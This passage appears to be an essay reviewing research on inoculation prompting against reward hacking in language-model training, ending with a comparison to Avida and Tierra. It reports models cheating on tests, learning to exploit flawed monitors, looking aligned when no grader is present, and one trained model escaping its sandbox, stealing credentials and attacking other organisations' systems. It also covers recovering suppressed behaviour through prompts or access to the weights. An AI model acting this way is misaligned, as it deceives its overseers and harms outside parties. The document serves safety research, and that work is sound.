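In *Vili Kohonen's Shortform*, Kohonen objects that inoculation limits bad generalisation but should not be used against reward hacking itself. A coding model that spends its training on exploits gets little practice at fixing bugs, and permitting exploits can make this worse. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to cheat soonest when the prompt asked it to.

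The evidence is mixed on whether the cheating continues after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models that used an exploit nearly 100 percent of the time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the inoculation prompt. *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection against learning to cheat, with some loss of performance and large differences between runs.

That study also found that penalising the attempts a monitor flagged worked better than discarding them. However, inaccurate monitors made the model worse at coding, and the model sometimes learned to exploit their flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with penalties and found that the best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole.

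Supporters can reply that inoculation is a backup for exploits that developers miss. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmful those exploits could be. The researchers trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader to satisfy, so many ordinary tests would have missed the problem. One of the researchers recommends attacking environments to find their flaws, monitoring training, and using inoculation to limit the harm from any exploits that remain.

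Anthropic already uses inoculation in roughly this way. According to its risk reports, cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that developers find the method practical, but not how much misbehaviour it prevented in those models.

### Bringing the permission back

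Removing the permission at deployment does not erase what the model learned under it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset designed to give GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona. When asked their name in a certain format, models trained on it without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

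This matters for coding models because a customer's prompt, such as a request to get the tests passing by any means, could resemble the permission by accident.

Reinforcement learning may carry less of this risk, since the model learns from its own attempts and reasons before acting. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both features in supervised training. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that called for wrong answers. When they tested it on other questions with the same prompt, 22 percent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 12 percent if it had trained on its own. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the rate from 6 to 3 percent. The reasoning may help because it repeats the innocent explanation for each wrong answer. These experiments did not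 use reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the effect remains in production models.

Africa and Holmes propose permitting the bad behaviour during training with a prompt that users cannot type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary, teach the model to associate it with the behaviour, use it as the inoculation prompt, and remove it before deployment. In one test, they trained a Qwen model on reckless sports advice. Typing the English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time after ordinary inoculation with some clean examples mixed in, and 0.1 percent after training with the token.

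The behaviour is still in the model, and the token only makes it harder to reach. Attackers with access to the weights could partly recover it in two of the three models tested. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for dangerous prompts before deployment. The prompts that best recover the suppressed behaviour tend to produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's.

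### How much depends on the wording

Small changes in the wording of the permission can matter. Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompts to train a model not to agree with users' wrong answers in maths. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but it was much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond".

General permissions can also fail. Jose trained models on realistic reward hacks, such as code that looked reasonable but stored the test answers as a fallback. A simple line calling reward hacking desirable made little difference to the resulting misalignment. Only one prompt prevented the misalignment, a long one adapted from the instructions Jose had used to generate the examples.

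This is a serious problem for inoculation as a backup, because a developer cannot describe in detail an exploit that nobody has found. But Jose used supervised training, and general permissions did work in reinforcement-learning experiments by MacDiarmid's group and by Jose and Stastny. However, the researchers in those reinforcement-learning experiments knew the exploits and had described them to the models. A better test would give a general permission, leave in an exploit that the prompt does not describe, and measure misalignment after the model finds it.

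Part of the benefit may come from something other than permission. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines whether any fixed line in the training prompts can tie the bad behaviour to that line, so that the behaviour fades when the line is removed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wichers's unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. Tan and colleagues also found that a harmless prompt worded much like one of their successful ones did not prevent misalignment.

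Inoculating only the bad examples should weaken the link to the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that this reduced leakage of the unwanted behaviour on average across six setups, compared with inoculating every example. However, the developer has to know which examples are bad, and will not know this for exploits they have missed.

### Parasites admitted on purpose

Avida's experimenters also deliberately allowed exploitation, but they did so to see how it affected the hosts. A developer who uses inoculation would be glad if the model never found an exploit.

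Avida's rule that clears an infection when the host divides is a closer match to inoculation, which is meant to keep exploits learned in training from carrying over to deployment. But Avida's rule removes the infection completely, whereas an inoculated model keeps what it learned, and the right prompt can recover it.

Telling a language model that an exploit is allowed can change what it learns, because the model already associates cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. This permission has no equivalent in Tierra or Avida, where a parasite passes on the same code whether or not the designer approves of parasitism.
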